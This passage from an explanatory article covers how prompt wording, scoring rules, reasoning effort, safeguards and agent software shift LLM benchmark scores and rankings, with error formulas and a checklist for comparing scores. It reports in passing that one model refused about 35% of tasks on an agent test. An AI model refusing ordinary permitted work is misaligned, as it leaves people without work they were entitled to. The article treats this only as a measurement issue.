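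The advantage disappeared on the 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and suspects that LoRA's gradients are harder to combine this way. Both large models used LoRA and neither small one did, so the results don't show whether LoRA or size was responsible. The method also needs a separate gradient for each template, so the memory needed for gradients grows with the number of templates.

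Shuffling all the templates together gave the best accuracy on three of the four models, but it did not reliably make answers more consistent. Two other, more elaborate methods, which reward a model for treating different versions of a question alike, usually did no better than shuffling. One of them made the Llama models more consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones.

None of the methods removed the problem. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% of average performance on the larger Llama model and 57% on the smaller one. Much of the remaining variation came from particular combinations of template and question. A template that hurt one question often helped another, so the gap between the best and worst results was on average 54% smaller when Sadrieh compared whole-dataset scores instead of results on individual questions.

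The gaps were smaller when Sadrieh ranked possible answers by probability instead of scoring what the models wrote. Under probability ranking, most of the training methods were statistically indistinguishable for the larger Qwen model. The two scoring rules therefore lead to different conclusions about how much the training helped.

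## Comparing published scores

Two published scores for the same benchmark can come from very different ways of testing. Meta reported 78.6% for Llama3-8B on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, while Mistral's paper reported 55.5% for Mistral-7B, an apparent gap of 23 points. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested both models the same way and reported 79.3% for Llama3-8B and 78.6% for Mistral-7B.

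Most of the apparent gap between Llama and Mistral came from differences in how they were tested. Meta gave Llama 25 solved examples, followed by the question with lettered options, and scored the letter it chose. Mistral AI used no examples and apparently scored the text of each option separately. On a Hugging Face leaderboard that used 25 examples for both models and scored the option texts, Llama got 60.2% and Mistral got 60.0%.

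### What a higher score has to assume

To conclude that model A is better than model B at a task because it scored higher on a benchmark, you need six premises. The table shows how prompts can make each one false.

| Premise | What can make it false |
|---|---|
| 1. A's published score is higher than B's. | Nothing about the prompt, since a reader can check this directly |
| 2. Both models took the test under the same conditions. | Different examples, layouts, instructions or reasoning effort |
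| 3. The scoring rule recognized both models' correct answers equally well. | A template that leads one model to answer in a form the program can't read |
| 4. A would also lead with other reasonable prompts. | Wording, punctuation or an order of examples that happens to suit A |
| 5. A would also lead on other questions of the same kind. | Prompt effects that differ from question to question, if the benchmark is small |
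| 6. The benchmark presents the task as users would. | Typos and unusual wordings that are common in use but absent from the benchmark |

Giving both models the same prompt guarantees premise 2 but not premise 4. Rankings changed in the negation test, FormatSpread and Brittlebench even though the models shared prompts. Some instability of this kind comes from a failure of premise 3 rather than premise 4, since Hua and colleagues made rankings much more stable by replacing probability scoring with a judge.

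Ordinary statistics can test premise 5, but many researchers don't test it. In a review of 445 benchmark articles cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A model can lead on the fixed set without leading on the wider population.

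### How far a prompt can move the gap

Suppose that changing the prompt shifts each model's score with a standard deviation of *s* points, and that the two models' shifts have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the difference between their scores is then *s*² + *s*² − 2*rs*², or 2*s*²(1 − *r*). Averaging over *k* independently chosen prompts divides this by *k*, so

*standard deviation of the difference = s × √(2(1 − r) / k)*

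The table gives the result in points for *s* = 3.

| Correlation *r* | 1 prompt | 4 prompts | 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With *r* = 0 and a single prompt, the scores of two models with the same average ability would differ by more than 4.2 points about a third of the time.

A shared prompt helps only to the extent that it shifts both models' scores in the same direction. If two companies each choose their own prompt, the shifts are unrelated and their correlation, *r*, is 0. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats and found that the same format was better for both LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, which gives a rough estimate of *r* for models that share a prompt. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the chance of such a match is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, so *r* is about 0.22. The shared prompt would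 then reduce the 4.2 points only to 3.7.

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. They also found that different models did not consistently score higher with the same templates.

Sampling error from the limited number of questions is often smaller than the effect of changing the prompt. On 1,000 questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 points. When two models answer the same questions, the gap between their scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up 15% of the benchmark and the models are about equally good, the standard error of the gap is √(0.15 / 1,000), or 1.2 points.

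With one prompt and *s* = 3, the prompt therefore contributes over three times as much error as the sampling of questions. The combined error, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 4.4 points. Using 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 would lower this only to 4.3. Asking the original 1,000 questions with each of 12 prompts would lower it to 1.7 and require a similar number of answers.

The balance changes if *s* is small, as it seems to be for many recent models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing tested three models on MMLU questions with four prompts, and the models' average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. That range suggests an *s* of about 0.7, and so a prompt error of about 1.0 point for a single prompt. Individual models may have varied more than the average did.

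### One prompt for every model

The simplest rule for a fair comparison is to give every model the same prompt. Gu and colleagues defend it as practical. It needs only one run per model, anyone can reproduce the result, and a score in one paper can be compared directly with a score in another. Their standard, OLMES, covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and fixes details that papers often leave out:

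- The question follows "Question:" and the prompt ends with "Answer:", with a few exceptions.
- A space comes before each option letter, so that tokenizers produce the same token for the letter in the list and in the answer.
- Five solved examples, chosen by hand, have a balanced mix of answers.
- Two line breaks separate the examples.
- If a benchmark has more than 1,500 questions, the evaluator usually uses a fixed random sample of 1,000.

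The researchers justify the sample of 1,000 questions by arguing that variation from prompt formatting and similar choices would usually outweigh the precision gained by adding more. The arithmetic above supports this argument when *s* is large, but using a single prompt does not reduce that larger error.

OLMES makes one exception to the common prompt. It tests each model both by having it choose a letter and by comparing the probabilities of the option texts, then keeps the higher score, because either method alone would understate some models' ability. Early in training, models can't yet answer by letter, although they may have learned the answers. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of 15 models scored close to chance by letter but did better by option text. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% by letter and only 69.0% by option text.

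The main objection to using the same prompt for every model is that it may suit some models better than others. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the paraphrases by hand, and kept about 200 per task. They then tested each paraphrase on up to 16 open models, using 100 questions. Including 14 other tasks and four OpenAI models, the study covered 39 tasks and 20 models.

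The models' rankings changed with the paraphrase of the prompt, even though every model received the same paraphrases. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one paraphrase and ninth with another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases put the models in mostly opposite orders. These pairs are the worst of thousands, so they exaggerate the usual disagreement. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all the paraphrases from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder ones. Answers on the harder tasks had to match exactly to be scored as correct, so some of the disagreement there may come from the form of the answers.

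Using the benchmark's original instruction can also skew scores. For the four OpenAI models, all now old, it produced a higher score than the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

Gu and colleagues report that OLMES scores stay stable when the wording or examples change slightly within their recommendations. They expect larger differences with unnatural prompts, such as ones that label answer options with rare symbols. This is a reasonable defense of their prompt, but they tested only models without instruction tuning, on multiple-choice questions.

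### The best prompt for each model

A company building a product usually puts each user's input into a fixed template, and it can test many templates before launch. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that such a company should compare models by the score each one gets with its own best template. This comparison doesn't penalize a model for doing badly with wording that suits a different model.

They searched for good templates in stages. For the OpenAI models, they tried every paraphrase on ten questions, tested the best 100 on ten more, and then ran the best ten on the remaining questions. They found instructions that gave text-davinci-002, an older model, more than 90% accuracy on eight of ten tasks.

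The drawback is that developers can raise their scores under the rule by trying more prompts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten prompts will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average prompt, and the best of 100 about 2.5. With *s* = 3, those margins are 4.6 and 7.5 points, so two equally good models would differ by 2.9 points if one developer tried ten prompts and the other tried 100. The higher score can be genuine, since the model reaches it with that prompt, but the gap comes from the larger search.

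Developers can also test several versions of a model and report only the best score. Messing cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people vote between two models' replies.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured what prompt selection can do to a leaderboard. They studied embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. Some of these models accept an instruction describing the task. On the MTEB leaderboard, developers can supply their own instructions. The researchers ran six models on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts each and recalculated the rankings:

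- When bge-large used its best prompts and the others kept their default ones, it rose from fifth place to third.
- When one model used its best prompts and the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, even the one that was last by default.

The researchers describe the second case as an upper limit, because no developer controls rivals' prompts on a real leaderboard. A well-meaning developer could easily do the first. Most models also had published scores above their own median across prompts. All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

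The best prompt is also hard to identify. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts on random samples of GSM8K and MMLU questions, using three small models and five samples of each size. With samples of 200 MMLU questions, Mistral-7B had a different best prompt in each of the five samples. Even for Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, where the rankings had an average correlation of 0.91, five samples produced three different best prompts.

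In the paper's figures, rankings were more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B, but less stable for the other two models. The paper nevertheless describes rankings on MMLU as more stable.

The instability mostly affects prompts with similar scores, so choosing the wrong one may reduce accuracy only slightly. But the instability also inflates the published maximum, because the winning prompt's score is partly due to luck on the questions used to select it. Du and colleagues tried penalizing prompts with variable results by subtracting from their average scores. This raised accuracy on new samples in six of 18 setups, lowered it in four and made no difference in eight. Mizrahi and colleagues advise scoring the chosen prompt on fresh questions, which addresses the inflation more directly. A fair comparison also requires the same amount of prompt searching for every model.

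### A distribution over prompts

An evaluator can instead run every model with many prompts and compare all the scores. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers presenting a new model use its average score across prompts, since this shows how well the model performs across different wordings.

The average and the maximum can give very different impressions. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B had one of the two highest maximum scores, 0.74, but its average over all the paraphrases was only 0.17. For general-purpose products such as chatbots, the researchers propose a combined score:

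*combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))*

This gives Falcon-7B 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.32. A model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.50 would get 0.54.

Estimating a model's average score across prompt wordings can take no more compute than a normal run. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues picked a random paraphrase for each question, so a single pass through the questions sampled many wordings. Estimating the full distribution of scores is harder, because running 100 templates on MMLU's 14,000 questions would require 1.4 million answers per model.

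Maia Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, estimates the distribution from a small fraction of those answers:

1. Collect a pool of templates and a set of questions.
2. Run a small share of the possible template–question pairs, chosen so that every template and every question comes up about equally often.
3. Give each template *i* a quality *θᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty *βⱼ*. Choose the values that best fit the observed results, using *probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))*.
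4. Use the formula to predict the results of the pairs that were not run.
5. Average the real and predicted results for each template, sort the templates by score, and read off the median or any other point.

For a template with a quality of 1 and a question with a difficulty of −0.5, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about an 82% chance of a correct answer. More elaborate versions also estimate a template's quality from features of its text, such as whether it contains dashes or colons, so that results for one template help estimate the quality of similar ones.

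On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates with only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. The median score took the least data to estimate, and the scores of the best and worst few percent of templates took more.

PromptEval's basic formula assumes that a good template helps on every question. But Sadrieh found that particular combinations of template and question accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual questions, so PromptEval will often mispredict single answers. These errors can cancel when averaged over many questions, and Maia Polo and colleagues found only small errors when they compared their estimates with complete results. They also proved that the estimates converge on the true distribution, but the proof assumes the formula is correct, so the comparison is stronger evidence.

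In their MMLU results, the choice of rule hardly matters for first place, because Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first of the 15 models with every template. Most models' scores on a single subject, however, varied by around 10 points between the best and worst templates, so a claim about one subject is much less secure than a claim about the whole benchmark.

### Which prompts belong in the distribution?

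The result also depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. Messing originally had a fifth MMLU prompt, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. With the other four prompts, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall estimate. Including the fifth and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised this to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth prompt because all the prompts were supposed to request the same answer format. Excluding it makes sense for measuring knowledge, but someone studying how models handle incomplete instructions would want to keep it.

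Kishore (2026) calls the choice of admissible prompts "a substantive decision, not a technical one" in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters. Scores look too unstable when paraphrases change the task and too stable when the paraphrases are nearly identical. Kishore advises evaluators to define the task first, vary only features that should not matter, and have two experts confirm that the prompt versions are equivalent.

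A few incorrect prompt paraphrases may have little effect on how models rank. Of the paraphrases that Mizrahi and colleagues generated automatically, about 10% were wrong for the simple language tasks and 16% for the harder ones. Leaving them in hardly changed the order of the models, whether the researchers used the maximum, average or combined score.

### How many prompts are enough?

The formula for the gap can be rearranged to give the number of prompts needed to bring the prompt error down to *e* points:

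*k = 2s²(1 − r) / e²*

To get an error of 1 point with *r* = 0, an evaluator needs 18 prompts if *s* is 3 but only two if *s* is 1. The evaluator can estimate *s* from a small trial, but an estimate from three or four prompts is very uncertain, which is why Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gave models up to ten versions of each question, following a method by Lior and colleagues (2025). According to *Don't Measure Once* (2026), Lior and colleagues derive the number of repeated runs needed for a reliable result. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) reports that 16 prompts are enough for a stable estimate of how much a model's answers vary, but those prompts are different questions rather than different templates.

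Repeating the same prompt usually improves reliability less than adding new prompts. Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings of students' written requests. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the students' responses. It was 0.74 with one rating model, one prompt and one run. Running that prompt five times raised it to 0.78, and using four prompts once each raised it to 0.84. Kishore chose the sizes of the effects in the simulation, so these figures are an example of the method, not measurements of a real model.

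Messing used real MMLU data to compare ways to allocate a fixed evaluation budget. Repeating every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first, then new prompts once the questions ran out. The plan started with questions because prompt effects were small in this test. With *s* = 3, adding prompts much earlier would be better.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

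The rules can produce different winners from the same results. In the invented example from the start, Model X scored 80, 78 and 66 with three prompts, and Model Y scored 74, 76 and 75.

| Purpose | Rule | Score to compare | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking research over time | Common prompt | Prompt 1 | 80 | 74 |
| Estimating the upper limit of ability | Best prompt for each model | Highest | 80 | 76 |
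| Predicting a typical user's experience | Distribution | Average | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| Predicting an unlucky user's experience | Distribution | Lowest | 66 | 74 |

Low cost and reproducibility matter most when tracking research progress. Testing every model with the same prompt can show that models have improved by 30 points over several years, even if it can't show which of two models is ahead by one point.

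To estimate the highest score a model can reach, evaluators should use the best prompt they found and report how many prompts they tried. The result is only a lower bound, since an untried prompt might do better.

Prompts meant to predict users' experience should resemble what users write. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the median score across prompt templates for typical performance and the 5th percentile for users who know little about prompting. They treat the 95th percentile as what an expert could achieve. Tidy paraphrases written by a language model may still miss real users' typos and vague requests.

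### What current model reports disclose

Readers can apply these rules only if they know the setup. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues wrote that some reports, including those on Meta's LLaMA, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, did not disclose their instruction templates. When NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for benchmark evaluations in early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

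Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, can now affect scores more than prompt wording. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, says the model scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on FrontierCode Diamond, a coding benchmark. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every level. Fable 5 leads throughout, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the effort setting.

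The maximum effort setting doesn't always produce the best score. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level listed for Fable 5's best result on the Vending-Bench benchmark from "max" to "high".

Safeguards can also change a score. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has a safety filter that passes some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a table compiled by R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a larger effect on another agent test, where Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The evaluators compared models separately on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and those where Opus 4.8 contributed. Anthropic also released the next version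 in two forms with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

For agents, the setup includes the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools and runs it step by step. In the same Terminal-Bench table, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own agent program, 0.9 points behind Fable 5. Messing treats agent software as part of the prompt and reanalyzed results from the previous version, Terminal-Bench 2.0, for 17 models and six programs. How well a model suited a particular program shifted its score with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. For the gap between two models, the standard deviation is 3.5 × √2, or about 4.9 points, so a 0.9-point lead is almost no evidence of which model is better.

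The published margins of error on Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflected only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. For four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, these margins did not overlap. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and agent software, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs. In its GPT-5 report, OpenAI also based its margins on repeated attempts at the same problems, and warned that this can make them too narrow.

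OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, so a better prompting setup could add at most 0.1 percentage points. A competitor's lower score could still come from a less suitable setup.

Independent testers can make comparisons easier by running many models themselves and publishing the settings they used. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists maximum effort, default sampling settings and a limit of 128,000 output tokens, and gives a margin of error for most scores.

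### Reading two scores side by side

1. Check that both scores come from the same version of the benchmark, the same questions and the same method of averaging.
2. Compare the examples, instructions, scoring rule, reasoning effort, safeguards and agent software. If they differ, look for someone who tested both models in the same way.
3. Find out how many prompts or model versions each developer tried before choosing the published result.
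4. Look for the share of replies that the scoring program could not read or the model refused to give. If it differs greatly between the models, the gap may not reflect ability at the task.
5. Estimate the sampling error from the number of questions and the prompt error from *s*, *r* and *k*. Use *r* = 0 if each model had its own prompt. Combine the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and treat a gap of less than twice the result as inconclusive.
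6. Choose the comparison that fits the purpose. An average over prompts is little help in choosing a model for a product with one carefully tested template.

Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points on 1,000 questions, and each developer used its own single prompt. With a sampling error of 1.2 points and *s* = 3, the combined error is 4.4 points, so the lead would have to exceed 8.8 points to be convincing. With *s* = 0.7, the combined error is 1.6 points, and a 5-point lead is enough. If neither report gives an estimate of *s*, the most useful check is to run both models with several prompts.
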